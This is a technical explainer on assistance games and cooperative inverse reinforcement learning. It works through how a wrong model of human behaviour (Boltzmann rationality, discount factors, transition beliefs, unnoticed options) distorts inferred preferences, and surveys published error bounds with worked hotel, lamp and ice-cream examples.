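# Assistance Games with a Wrong Model of the Person: Error Bounds and Worst-Case Guarantees

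## What is an assistance game, and what could go wrong with its model of the person?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI assistant who share one payoff, but only the person knows what earns it. The assistant has to infer the person's preferences from their actions while helping them. Computer scientists developed the model as an alternative to writing an objective by hand, which fails in well-known ways. For example, a vacuum robot that earns points for cleaning up dirt will score best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

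Inferring preferences from behaviour requires a human model, an assumption about how a person with given preferences will behave. Someone who orders the cheapest meal on the menu may care about money, or may not have seen the other options. No available human model is exactly right, and Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, warned that researchers could end up replacing the problem of specifying an objective with the equally hard problem of specifying the human. How much a wrong model harms the person depends on several steps between the modelling error and its effect on them, and most of the theory covers one step at a time.

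### The formal definition

The game builds on the Markov decision process, the standard model of a decision-maker who acts over time. At each step the world is in some state s, the decision-maker takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on s and a. A reward function assigns a number to each combination of state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so that with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The expected return of a policy is the discounted sum of its rewards, averaged over chance outcomes. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

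Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put two players into this setting, a human H and a robot R, and the title of their paper (CIRL for short) is still the other name for assistance games. Formally the game is a tuple

⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

where S is the set of states, Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the two players' actions, and T gives the probability of the next state from the current state and both actions. Θ is the set of possible preference parameters, and R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward when the person's parameter is θ. At the start, chance draws a first state and a θ from the distribution P₀. The person sees θ and the assistant does not. Both know P₀, the common prior, so the assistant starts out with the correct odds on what the person might want, which is already a generous assumption. From then on both players see the state and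 each other's actions, and both receive the same reward.

In one of the paper's examples, the players make office supplies. A batch of p paperclips and q staples is worth θp + (1 − θ)q, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items, and then the assistant, acting alone, makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose people make two staples when θ is below 1/3, two paperclips when it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. If the assistant starts with every θ equally likely and sees two staples, it can conclude that θ is below 1/3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when no more evidence is coming, the assistant does best by acting on the mean of its belief. That mean is now 1/6, so the assistant makes 90 staples.

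### What optimality promises

If the person follows a fixed policy πᴴ that the assistant knows, the game becomes a problem for a single decision-maker. The person is then part of the environment, and the probabilities of their actions depend in a known way on s and θ. Only θ is hidden. Planning problems in which part of the state is hidden are called partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), and *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) calls this one an assistance POMDP. The assistant can summarize everything it has seen as a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible θ. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) studied essentially this version two years before the general game appeared, and it allowed the fixed human policy to be arbitrarily bad as long as the assistant knew it.

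A solution is a best response to πᴴ, meaning that no other assistant policy has a higher expected return against it. If the assistant can choose to do nothing, the person does at least as well on average with the assistant as without it. Because the assistant is uncertain about what the person wants, it also has reason to gather information when a mistake would be serious. In the off-switch game, a small assistance game in which the person can shut the assistant down, this uncertainty gives the assistant a reason to allow the shutdown.

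These guarantees are averages over P₀, and they all assume that the person follows πᴴ. Even a perfectly rational person may not, since someone who knows that the assistant is learning can choose actions to teach it. Hadfield-Menell (2021) showed in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that purely communicative strategies can perform arbitrarily poorly when the assistant interprets the person's code differently than the person intends.

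### One Bayesian update

The usual choice for πᴴ is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options with exponentially higher probability. In the form that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use for many kinds of feedback, the probability that a person picks option c is

P(c | θ) = exp(β·R(c; θ)) / Σ exp(β·R(c′; θ))

with the sum running over all the options c′. The parameter β sets how reliable the person is: at β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows it approaches the best option every time. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula as the least committal (maximum-entropy) description of someone whose choices fall short of the best by a given amount on average. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists further justifications from psychology and physics, but also argues that inferring people's values accurately will take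 richer models of bounded rationality.

Now for some numbers. An assistant books hotel rooms for a traveller who has one of two preferences. Either a quiet room is worth 1 to her and a cheap room 0, or the other way round. Most travellers want cheap rooms, so the prior probability of "quiet" is 0.3. The assistant watches her book one room herself, and she takes the quiet one. With β = 2, a traveller who wants quiet does this with probability e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88, and one who wants a cheap room with probability 0.12. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood and rescales:

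P(quiet | her choice) = (0.3 × 0.88) / (0.3 × 0.88 + 0.7 × 0.12) ≈ 0.76

So the assistant books a quiet room next time. If it had assumed β = 0.5, the same choice would have moved the probability only to 0.41, and it would have booked the cheap room. The assistant cannot tell from a single choice which β is right.

Using the wrong kind of model is a worse fault than using the wrong β. Suppose the traveller takes whatever the website lists first, nine times out of ten, and the website lists quiet rooms first. Her bookings then carry no information about her preference, and the correct probability stays at 0.3 however many she makes. The Boltzmann assistant with β = 2 multiplies the odds on "quiet" by e² for every quiet booking and divides them by e² for every cheap one. After nine quiet bookings and one cheap one, it puts the odds at nearly four million to one. This is misspecification, a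 difference between the assumed model and the truth that more data will not remove, and here more data increases the error. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) makes the general point that a model with a fixed β treats systematic bias as uniform random noise.

Assuming a more rational person does not always help either. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who build one of two shapes out of blocks. At one point, placing a block at the side is the only best move for the first shape, but one of two equally good moves for the second. Even as β goes to infinity, a person who wants the second shape still makes that move half the time, so seeing it can at most double the odds on the first. From a prior of 0.3, the probability of the first shape rises to at most 0.46. If the person does want the first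 shape, the robot completes the wrong one, and the person can do nothing to prevent it. This happens because the robot's model assumes that people act as though the robot were not there.

The Boltzmann assumption may describe real people poorly. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models with recordings of five people building houses in Minecraft. A reward-maximising model that approximates Boltzmann rationality had a prediction error (cross-entropy) of 12.23, against 1.89 for the best model that simply imitated the recordings. The near-Boltzmann model also finished 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, while people finished 42 per cent. The gap is very large, though five builders are a small sample and some of the gap may come from how the model was trained.

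### From a wrong model to harm

Four quantities link a wrong assumption about a person to that person being worse off: error in the human model, estimation error, regret and harm. To see how they differ, suppose the traveller actually wants cheap rooms.

- The error in the human model is the gap between Boltzmann choice and her habit of taking the first room on the list.
- Estimation error is the distance between the inferred and the true reward function, in some stated measure. Here it is about as large as it can be, since the assistant has her preference backwards.
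- Regret is how much less she gets, by her true preferences, than the best available policy would have given her. That is 1 per booking.
- Harm is how much worse off she is than under a stated baseline. Without the assistant she would have ended up with a cheap room one time in ten, so against that baseline the assistant costs her 0.1 per booking.

The same bookings have a regret of 1 and a harm of 0.1. The harm would be different with another baseline, such as a competent travel agent, and formal accounts of harm differ on which baseline to use.

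A bound on one of these quantities does not imply a bound on the next without a further theorem. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that a tiny error in the human model can have a huge effect on the estimate, but that under an extra condition the effect stays in proportion to the error. Better prediction does not remove the need for such a condition, because Milli and Dragan found that a human model that predicts behaviour more accurately can still lead to worse inference.

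Hong and colleagues declined to bound regret in terms of the error in the estimated reward, because the assistant may use that reward in a new environment, and some environments amplify small differences between the inferred and the true reward. Different estimates can also lead to the same action. In the office-supplies game, an assistant with an estimate of 1/6 and another with an estimate of 1/4 both make 90 staples, because the best action changes only at 4/9. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a person who is still learning what is good, assuming only that the person's average regret shrinks to zero. No method can then guarantee a good estimate of the reward function, because someone who settles on the best option may reveal very little about how good the others are. But an observer who treats the person's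 latest action as the best one will accumulate hardly more regret than the person does.

If the assistant could have done nothing, a bound on its regret also bounds its harm, because its harm relative to having no assistant cannot exceed its regret. Large regret does not always mean harm, but it can. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) reports simulations in which the simulated people were still learning which options gave the highest rewards, and an assistant that modeled them as noisy experts could leave them worse off than no assistant at all.

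### Kinds of guarantee

Theorems about any of these steps also differ in what they guarantee. Fern and colleagues analysed a simple assistant that illustrates several kinds of guarantee. Before each of the person's actions, it offers help with one particular action, such as opening a particular door. If that action suits the person's goal, she accepts and gains 1. Otherwise she ignores the offer and loses nothing. The assistant always offers the action that suits the goals with the largest total prior probability, among those not yet ruled out. Every refusal therefore rules out at least half of the remaining prior probability, so a person whose goal has prior probability p can refuse at most log₂(1/p) offers.

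Averaging over goals turns this into a guarantee in expectation: the expected number of refusals is at most the entropy of the prior, a measure of how spread out it is. This doesn't protect a person with an unusual goal. Suppose one common goal has probability 0.9 and a hundred rare ones have 0.001 each. The average is then at most 1.13 refusals, but someone with a rare goal may have to refuse seven offers, one that suits the common goal and up to six more while the assistant narrows down the other hundred. If the assistant's prior is wrong, the bound on the average increases by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of goals and the assumed one.

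A worst-case guarantee over preferences closes that gap. If the same assistant treats all 101 goals as equally likely, nobody refuses more than six offers, whatever the true distribution. This raises the limit for people with the common goal from zero to six. The guarantee does not cover anyone whose goal is not on the list.

Both results also bound the number of mistakes without accounting for how serious each one is. Six wrong doors are a nuisance, but six wrong medicines could do serious harm. The theorem does not cover the medicines, because it assumes that unwanted help never hurts.

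When an assistant learns from a random sample of behaviour, the natural guarantee is one that holds with high probability. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that chooses the environments in which it watches an expert. Given enough data, the true reward lies within a stated region around the estimate with probability at least 1 − δ. In the remaining runs, at most one in twenty for δ = 0.05, the loss has no stated limit. A separate lemma uses the region to derive a worst-case bound on regret across a known, finite set of environments. Outside that set, a bias can remain however much data the learner collects. The basic result holds when the expert is optimal apart from random noise of a known strength. Otherwise, the bound grows by a term proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

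Guarantees for repeated play usually concern a running total. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets the preference change from round to round, in any sequence fixed in advance. Over T rounds, the players' total reward falls short of 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned by an amount that grows only as T to the power 3/4, up to logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per round therefore approaches zero as T grows. No efficient algorithm can improve on the 63 per cent unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. However, a disastrous result in one round would barely change the total over many good ones. The result also does not cover preferences that shift in response to earlier play, and it holds only if the person follows the algorithm the theorem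 specifies for her.

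## Can a small error about how people behave cause a large error about what they want?

A small error about how people behave can cause a large error about what they want, unless the assumed human model meets the extra condition that Hong and colleagues identified. How serious this problem is therefore depends largely on what that condition is and how often real models meet it.

### Measuring the two errors

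The assistant in their paper has a record of the states a person was in and the actions she took. It uses maximum likelihood, which means that it picks the preference parameter under which the recorded actions were most probable:

θ̃ = argmax Σ log π̃(a | s; θ)

The sum runs over the record, and π̃ is the assumed human model. Unlike the Bayesian update in the hotel example, this method has no prior and returns a single value instead of a probability for each possible value. If the assistant could put the person's real behaviour π* into the same formula, it would get θ*. Hong and colleagues treat θ* as the true parameter and measure estimation error as the squared distance between θ̃ and θ*.

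This definition leaves out ordinary sampling error, because θ* contains that error too. When a person has made only a few choices, even the right human model can lead to a wrong estimate of what she wants. The definition also requires that one parameter fit the behaviour best. For the traveller who books whatever the website lists first, every θ fits equally well, so there is no θ* to compare with.

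The paper measures the error in the human model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π*/π̃) over the actions that the person really takes. It is zero when the two models agree. If someone turns left 88 per cent of the time, the divergence is about 0.0005 when the assumed probability is 87 per cent, and 0.33 when it is 50 per cent.

Hong and colleagues measure the error in the model of the person's behavior in two ways. The worst-case divergence is the largest value over all states and all preference parameters. The weighted divergence is an average over the states the person actually visits, so errors about states that never come up don't count. The negative theorem holds even when the worst-case divergence is tiny, and the positive theorem requires only a small weighted divergence, so neither result depends on a convenient choice of measure.

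### A wrong model built around the data

The negative theorem relies on changing the model only at the actions the assistant happens to have observed. Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a bandit (a decision problem with a single state) in which the assistant sees one action.

A person sets a lamp's brightness a between 0 and 1. Her parameter θ, also between 0 and 1, is higher the more she likes bright light, and she picks brightness a with probability density 2θa + 2(1 − θ)(1 − a). The assistant sees her pick 0.9. Under the true model, that choice has density 0.2 + 1.6θ, which is highest at θ = 1, so the right estimate of θ is 1.

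The assistant could have a model that differs from the true one only for people with θ = 0. In a window 0.0001 wide around 0.9, the model sets the density of their choices at 2 instead of 0.2, and it lowers the density everywhere else by about 0.02 per cent so that the total probability is still 1. The observed choice then has density 2 at θ = 0 and at most 1.8 at any other θ. The maximum likelihood estimate is therefore θ = 0, and the assistant dims the lamp for someone who wants it bright.

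The worst-case divergence between the two models is about 0.00013. Making the window ten times narrower cuts the divergence to about a tenth but does not change the wrong estimate. The estimate can be wrong in this way at any level of accuracy short of perfection.

In the general proof, we likewise choose a wrong parameter far from θ*, then raise the density under it in a window around each recorded action, and nowhere else, until it fits the record better than θ* does. A longer record needs more windows, but each can be as narrow as necessary because the actions lie on a continuum. Hong and colleagues state that the resulting squared error is at least half the largest squared distance between any two parameters. A quarter is the safe figure, because if θ* lies in the middle of the range, no parameter is more than half the range away, so the squared error is at most a quarter of the largest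 squared distance.

Reversing the estimate takes a larger error in the assumed model when there are few actions. Suppose the lamp had ten settings and the person chose the ninth. Someone with θ = 0 does that 3 per cent of the time, and someone with θ = 1 does it 17 per cent of the time. To reverse the estimate, the assumed model would have to raise the 3 per cent above 17 per cent, which is a divergence of about 0.1.

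An obvious objection is that whoever builds the bad model has to know about the 0.9 beforehand. No real person's biases depend on what is in an assistant's records.

### The same dispute in Bayesian statistics

Statisticians were discussing the same construction years earlier. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) compares two models of a quantity between 0 and 1 after a single measurement of 1/2. The models are nearly identical, except that for 99.9 per cent of the parameter values, a result within a tiny interval around 1/2 is a billion times less likely under the second model. Applying Bayes' rule to the second model therefore all but excludes those parameter values, and the estimated mean moves from 1/2 to nearly 1.

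Owhadi and colleagues prove that, with any amount of data, arbitrarily small changes to a model can move the conclusion anywhere in the range that the prior allowed, provided that the measurements are precise enough. They call this brittleness. They add that Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite.

They also answer the objection about knowing the data beforehand. They argue that the worst case always depends on the data in this kind of sensitivity analysis, so anyone who dismisses it for that reason would have to dismiss the whole method. But they grant that robustness can also be judged in other ways, such as by asking how much the conclusions differ when the data are random. That seems the better test for an assistant, since people have their biases before anyone records what they do.

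Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proved that the shift in a Bayesian conclusion is at most a constant times the change in the log-likelihood. This is compatible with the brittleness result because the two measure the change in the model differently. The brittleness result treats two models as close if they predict nearly the same distribution of data at every parameter value. Sprungk compares them only at the observed data and averages over parameter values. By Sprungk's measure, the two models with the gap are far apart, since a factor of a billion is a difference of about 21 in the log-likelihood. Hong and colleagues' divergences resemble the brittleness measure, so a small divergence does not ensure that Sprungk's bound is small.

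Even under Sprungk's measure, the constant in the bound grows as the data narrow down the answer. Cvetković and Lie (2025), in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, showed that conclusions in general become more sensitive to errors in the model as they become more definite, so the growth isn't just the result of a loose bound.

### A condition that prevents it

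Owhadi and colleagues left open which stability condition would rule out brittleness. Strong log-concavity does so for maximum-likelihood inference of rewards. It is a condition on the curve of the record's log-likelihood, averaged per action, against θ. Log-concavity means that this curve has no second peak and no dips. Strong log-concavity with constant c means that it also bends downwards everywhere at least as sharply as the parabola −(c/2)θ². The average log-likelihood at distance d from the peak is then at least (c/2)d² lower than at the peak. The altered lamp model violates strong log-concavity because the spike at θ = 0 is a second peak.

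Under this condition, Hong and colleagues' positive theorem gives

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × weighted divergence

With unlimited data, the proof is short. The assumed model fits best at θ̃, so its fit at θ* is worse by at least c/2 times the squared error. Its fit at θ̃ is, on average, no better than the true model's fit at θ*, because no model predicts behaviour better than the one that generates it. The assumed model's fit at θ* is therefore worse than its best fit by no more than the gap between the two models' fits at θ*, which is the weighted divergence. Multiplying by 2/c gives the bound. With finite data, the assumed model at its estimate can fit the record better than the true model does at θ*, because the estimate may fit random variation. The published proof drops the term that would reflect this.

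With c = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, which corresponds to a distance of 0.2. In the hotel example, let θ, which ranges from −1 to 1, be how much more the traveller values a quiet room than a cheap one. The Boltzmann model with β = 2 then has c = 0.42, which is close to 0.5. A distance of 0.2 is a tenth of θ's range and would not change most decisions.

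Sampling error adds to the error from the wrong model. With c = 0.5 and 100 independent choices, the sampling error is typically about 0.14. It shrinks as the record grows, but the error from the wrong model remains. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) reports the same pattern in a simulation. The learner works from comparisons between courses of events that it cannot fully observe, so its beliefs about what happened are slightly wrong. More comparisons reduced the statistical error but did not remove the effect of a fixed error in those beliefs.

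The constant c depends on the flattest part of the curve, and the Boltzmann model is very flat where preferences are strong. Someone who already picks the quiet room 99 times out of 100 will hardly change her behaviour if she comes to want quiet more. If the range of θ in the hotel example includes such people, c falls to about 0.04, and the same divergence of 0.01 allows a distance of up to 0.7.

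*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows how this affects predictions when the errors are not chosen to cause harm. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann formula for two options. If people prefer option A to B with probability 0.99 and B to C with probability 0.02, the model predicts that they prefer A to C with probability 0.67. If small accidental errors in training change the 0.99 to 0.9801, the prediction drops to 0.50. If they change it to 0.9999, the prediction rises to 0.995 by the paper's formula, although the printed figure is 0.96.

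In other cases the condition fails altogether. Hong and colleagues give a navigation problem as a counterexample. A smaller example shows how this can happen. A person stands at a junction where the left street leads to a café and a bookshop and the right street leads home. The parameter θ runs from 0 for someone who wants only books to 1 for someone who wants only coffee. People at either end usually turn left, and people in the middle, who care less about either shop, turn left half the time. A long record of mostly left turns therefore fits both ends of the range well and the middle badly.

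Suppose the café is slightly closer, so that coffee lovers turn left 88 per cent of the time and book lovers 87 per cent. The assistant has the two distances the wrong way round, so it expects 87 per cent from coffee lovers and 88 per cent from book lovers. When it watches a coffee lover turn left 88 per cent of the time, it concludes that she wants books. The divergence is only 0.0005, but the estimation error is as large as it can be. This time there are just two actions, and the mistake is an ordinary one unrelated to the record. Even the right model would need thousands of turns to tell the two kinds of people apart. Watching which door she goes through would show what she wants much sooner.

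Villin and colleagues point out that if a person's choices are less random than the learner assumes, the learner infers a scaled-up version of her reward. If her β is twice the assumed value, a true parameter of 1 is inferred as 2. By Hong and colleagues' measure, squared distance, this is a large error, even though it doesn't change the best action in any environment. Partly for this reason, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a different distance and reach a much more pessimistic conclusion.

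### The bound for a short-sighted person

Applying the theorem to a particular bias requires knowing how much divergence the bias causes. Hong and colleagues derive bounds for two biases: false beliefs about what one's actions will do, and myopia, which means giving too little weight to later rewards. For myopia, the bound depends on the person's discount factor and the one the assistant assumes. With four actions, a maximum reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95, the divergence is at most 640.

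A bound of 640 on the divergence is no help. An assistant that assumed people choose uniformly at random among the four actions would have a divergence of at most ln 4, or about 1.4. With c = 0.5, a divergence of 640 would allow the estimate to be 51 units away from the truth, when no single reward is larger than 1. The bound of 640 is so large because a reward of 1 at every step is worth 100 in total at a discount factor of 0.99 and only 20 at 0.95, and the proof has to allow for decisions in which that whole difference is at stake. Most decisions have less at stake, so the actual divergence may be far smaller, but someone would have to measure it to find out.

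### Experiments

Hong and colleagues measured how errors in the assumed human model affect the inferred reward. They used a gridworld, in which the demonstrator moves between squares on a small map, and Lunar Lander, a simple video game about landing a spacecraft. They gave simulated demonstrators known biases, varied how far the assumed model was from the demonstrator's real behaviour, and recorded the error in the inferred reward. The error shrank as the assumed model improved, in line with the positive theorem. They found the same tendency in demonstrations from 10 people.

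This is decent evidence that the bad cases are not typical, at least for these biases in these two tasks, but it can't rule them out. The negative theorem is about models deliberately chosen to cause large errors, and a handful of natural biases would almost never produce one by chance. A test of the worst case would have to search for the assumed model that produces the largest error while keeping the divergence below some limit.

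With human data, researchers can only estimate how far the assumed model is from a person's true behaviour model, because nobody knows the true one. Ten people are also too few to rule out a problem that affects a minority. Even if inference had worked well for all ten, it could fail for up to a quarter of the population (at 95 per cent confidence).

*Human irrationality* (2021) reports less encouraging results. It used randomly generated decision problems and a driving task to compare an assistant that knew which kind of irrationality a simulated person had with one that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did far more damage than any of the irrationalities did when the assistant knew about them. This doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues, since a Boltzmann model of a strongly biased person is not a small error.

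One example is a gridworld with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. The simulated person looks at most four steps ahead, sees only the bottom reward, and goes there. The assistant assumes she is Boltzmann-rational. Such a person would go to the bottom only if that reward were worth at least nearly as much to her as the top one, so the assistant concludes that it is. But she didn't see the top reward, so her route contains no information about how much she would value it.

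## Which errors in the human model do the most damage?

The most damaging errors are about how much weight the person gives to the future, what her actions lead to, and which options she noticed. Misjudging how random her choices are does far less damage, even when the assistant is badly wrong.

### A human model as a function

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a human model as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. (Inverse reinforcement learning is the usual name for inferring rewards from behaviour.) The assistant assumes a function f, while the person really follows a function g. If her true reward function is R*, the assistant sees the policy g(R*) and settles on some reward function R̂ that would explain it:

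f(R̂) = g(R*)

The assistant knows the person's policy exactly, as if it had watched her for an unlimited time in every state, so there is no sampling error.

The model f is robust to misspecification with g if every R̂ that solves this equation is equivalent to R*, whatever R* is. The definition also requires that f would lead to an equivalent reward function if it were correct, and that f can produce every policy that g can. Without the second condition, the assistant might see behaviour that its model rules out, and the equation would have no solution.

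Skalse and Abate use "equivalent" in two senses. Two reward functions are equivalent in the weaker sense if they have the same optimal policies, and in the stronger sense if they rank all policies in the same order. Suppose a traveller values a quiet room at 1, a cheap one at 0.5 and a sea view at 0. She books the quiet room 80 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. An assistant that models her as Boltzmann-rational correctly infers that she values quiet most, but wrongly infers that she values the other two equally. Its estimate is equivalent to the truth only in the weaker sense, so when the quiet rooms sell out, it has to guess between the cheap room and the sea view.

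### Three standard models

An assistant that assumes the person acts optimally takes everything she does to be among the best available actions, and everything she never does to be worse. If she habitually makes even one mistake, the assistant will count a bad option among the best. Skalse and Abate proved that this model is not robust to any misspecification, even in the weaker sense.

The Boltzmann model does much better. In the weaker sense, it is robust to any behaviour where, in every state, the person takes each action sometimes and the best action most often. She can be careful about some decisions and careless about others, and the assistant will still learn what is best for her. This doesn't cover the traveller who takes whatever the website lists first, because the first room may be one she doesn't want. In the stronger sense, the model is robust only to errors in β, though these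 can be of any size.

The third standard model, maximum causal entropy, describes someone who maximises her reward plus a bonus, weighted by α, for behaving randomly. It differs from Boltzmann rationality when some actions leave more choices open than others. Suppose one road leads to a single restaurant worth 1 to her, and another leads to ten restaurants worth 0.9 each. With α = 0.5 and no discounting, she takes the second road 89 per cent of the time. An assistant that assumes Boltzmann rationality would conclude that the best meal is on that road. The maximum-entropy model is robust in the stronger sense only to a wrong α. Skalse and Abate found no simple description of the errors it is robust to in the weaker sense.

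In all three cases, a model can safely be wrong only about features of behaviour that don't affect the conclusion. The Boltzmann model can be wrong about how often someone takes her second-best option, because that frequency doesn't affect which option is best. The optimality model uses only the set of actions she takes, and any change to that set changes the conclusion.

### Why a slightly wrong discount factor can reverse a preference

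None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong transition function, which gives the probable results of each action. In 2022 Skalse and Abate presumed that if these were nearly right, the inferred ranking of policies would be nearly right too. Two years later they tested this by replacing equivalence with STARC, a distance that runs from 0 for reward functions that rank policies in the same order to 1 for those that rank them in opposite order. Most pairs of unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. They proved that any error in the discount factor, however small, rules out a guarantee that the inferred reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one, unless actions have no influence on what happens next. Any error in the transition function also rules out such a guarantee.

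The proof for the discount factor relies on potential shaping, a way of changing a reward function without changing behaviour. We pick any number Φ(s) for each state and add a term to the reward for moving from s to s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole trajectory, the discounted additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state. Every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount, so the person has no reason to act differently. But the additions cancel this way only when the discount factor is the γ in the formula.

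In a version of Skalse and Abate's three-state example, a person leaving work can go straight home, which is worth 0, or stop at an ice-cream stand first. The ice cream is worth a, and the stomach ache that follows one step later is worth −b, so the detour is worth a − γb, where γ = 0.9 is her discount factor. If a = 1 and b = 0, the detour is worth 1. Setting Φ = 40 at the stand raises a to 37 and b to 40, but the detour is still worth 37 − 0.9 × 40 = 1, so she behaves exactly as before.

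An assistant that assumes a discount factor of 0.95 cannot tell these two cases apart. It infers that the detour is worth 1 to her, and may settle on a = 1 and b = 0. Suppose that a = 37 and b = 40, and that her discount factor of 0.9 is a short-sighted mistake, because on reflection she would weigh the future at 0.95. Then the detour is worth 37 − 38 = −1, and the assistant recommends it anyway. The same reversal would occur with a = 181 and b = 200 if the assistant assumed 0.91 and that were the right weight.

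The loss is small compared with the pleasure of the ice cream, but it can be much larger when consequences last. A habit that gives a reward of 10 now and −1 at every later step has a total value of 1 at a discount factor of 0.9 and −9 at 0.95.

If she really wants to discount the future at 0.9, an assistant that assumes 0.95 may do no damage. If it infers her rewards with 0.95 and then plans with 0.95 in the same environment, it will recommend what she most often does, which is right for a Boltzmann-rational person. The inferred rewards can do damage when the assistant uses them in a different environment. Suppose a pharmacy offers a tablet that prevents stomach aches. Someone with b = 40 would pay a lot for it, but the assistant thinks she has no use for it. Even the right discount factor would not have helped, because her behaviour fits both b = 40 and having no use for the tablet. *Partial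 Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, for the standard models, this ambiguity is harmless only while the assistant stays in the environment where it learned the rewards.

Errors about what actions do can be just as bad. Skalse and Abate describe someone who moves around a grid and thinks the floor is slippery, so that a step to the right is equally likely to take her straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose she dislikes moving straight right (−1) and likes both diagonals (2 each), with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On a slippery floor, stepping right is worth (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 on average, so she steps right. Someone who also thinks the floor is slippery but gets 1 for any move to the right does the same. If the floor isn't slippery, the first person should go left and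 the second should go right, but an assistant that assumes they both know it isn't slippery will send both of them right.

Skalse and Abate have a broader negative result. If behaviour changes continuously with the reward function, as it does in the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, then arbitrarily small differences between the assumed and the real behaviour can lead to a STARC distance of almost 1. In the simplest counterexample, a traveller who very slightly prefers quiet rooms behaves almost like one who very slightly prefers cheap rooms, but the two rank the rooms in opposite order. STARC distance doesn't depend on the strength of preferences, so this counts as the worst possible error. The traveller would hardly notice the difference, so the result is less worrying than it sounds.

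### Why other theorems are more optimistic

Hong and colleagues proved bounds for the same two kinds of error, and their bounds shrink as the errors do. The two results don't contradict each other, because the analyses allow different sets of reward functions.

Skalse and Abate allow the ice cream and the stomach ache to have any pair of values. Behaviour reveals only a − γb, so every pair with the same a − γb fits equally well. Because the fit stays the same in one direction, the strong log-concavity condition in Hong and colleagues' theorem fails. The constant c is then 0, and the theorem gives no bound.

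Now suppose the assistant knows that the ache is always half as bad as the ice cream is good, so that b = a/2 and only a is unknown. A person with a = 1 who discounts at 0.9 acts as if the detour is worth 0.55. An assistant that assumes a discount factor of 0.95 expects the detour to be worth 0.525a, so it infers that a is 1.05. This 5 per cent error shrinks roughly in proportion to the gap between the discount factors. With β = 2 and a between 0 and 2, c is about 0.11, and Hong and colleagues' bound allows an error of up to 0.07.

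The error can be large even when there is only one unknown. If the ache is 1.08 times as bad as the ice cream is good, the two nearly cancel out, and a person with a = 1 slightly favours the detour. The assistant expects anyone who likes ice cream to slightly avoid the detour, so its best estimate is a = 0. The condition still holds, but c is only 0.0007, and the bound allows an error of about 2, which is the whole range of a.

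Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which most real problems don't have, and leave open whether strong log-concavity is common. Both objections are fair, but in Skalse and Abate's own framework a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to invalidate a guarantee. They acknowledge that their negative results may not hold when the assistant can rule out some reward functions. For example, if only one transition in the environment carries any reward, a wrong discount factor does not change which policies are optimal.

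How much damage an error does depends on how flexible the assistant's reward function is. If the function has only a few well-chosen unknowns, a slightly wrong discount factor may do little damage. A large neural network that can represent almost any reward function is closer to the case where nothing can be guaranteed. Restricting the reward function is also risky because the restriction has to be true of the person. If a designer leaves stomach aches out of the reward function, the assistant may reach a stable but wrong estimate of how much the person values ice cream.

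### Options the person did not notice

An assistant can also be wrong about what the person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that thinks she also considered a cheaper, larger bag will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

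Suppose three bags cost 1, 2 and 3. The shopper wants to save money, but she notices only the bags at 2 and 3, so she buys the one at 2. The assistant thinks she chose between the bags at 1 and 2. It starts by giving equal probability to "prefers cheap" and "prefers expensive", and under each hypothesis the reward changes by 1 for each unit of price. With β = 2, her choice lowers the assistant's probability of "prefers cheap" to 0.12. If the assistant had known which two bags she saw, that probability would have risen to 0.88.

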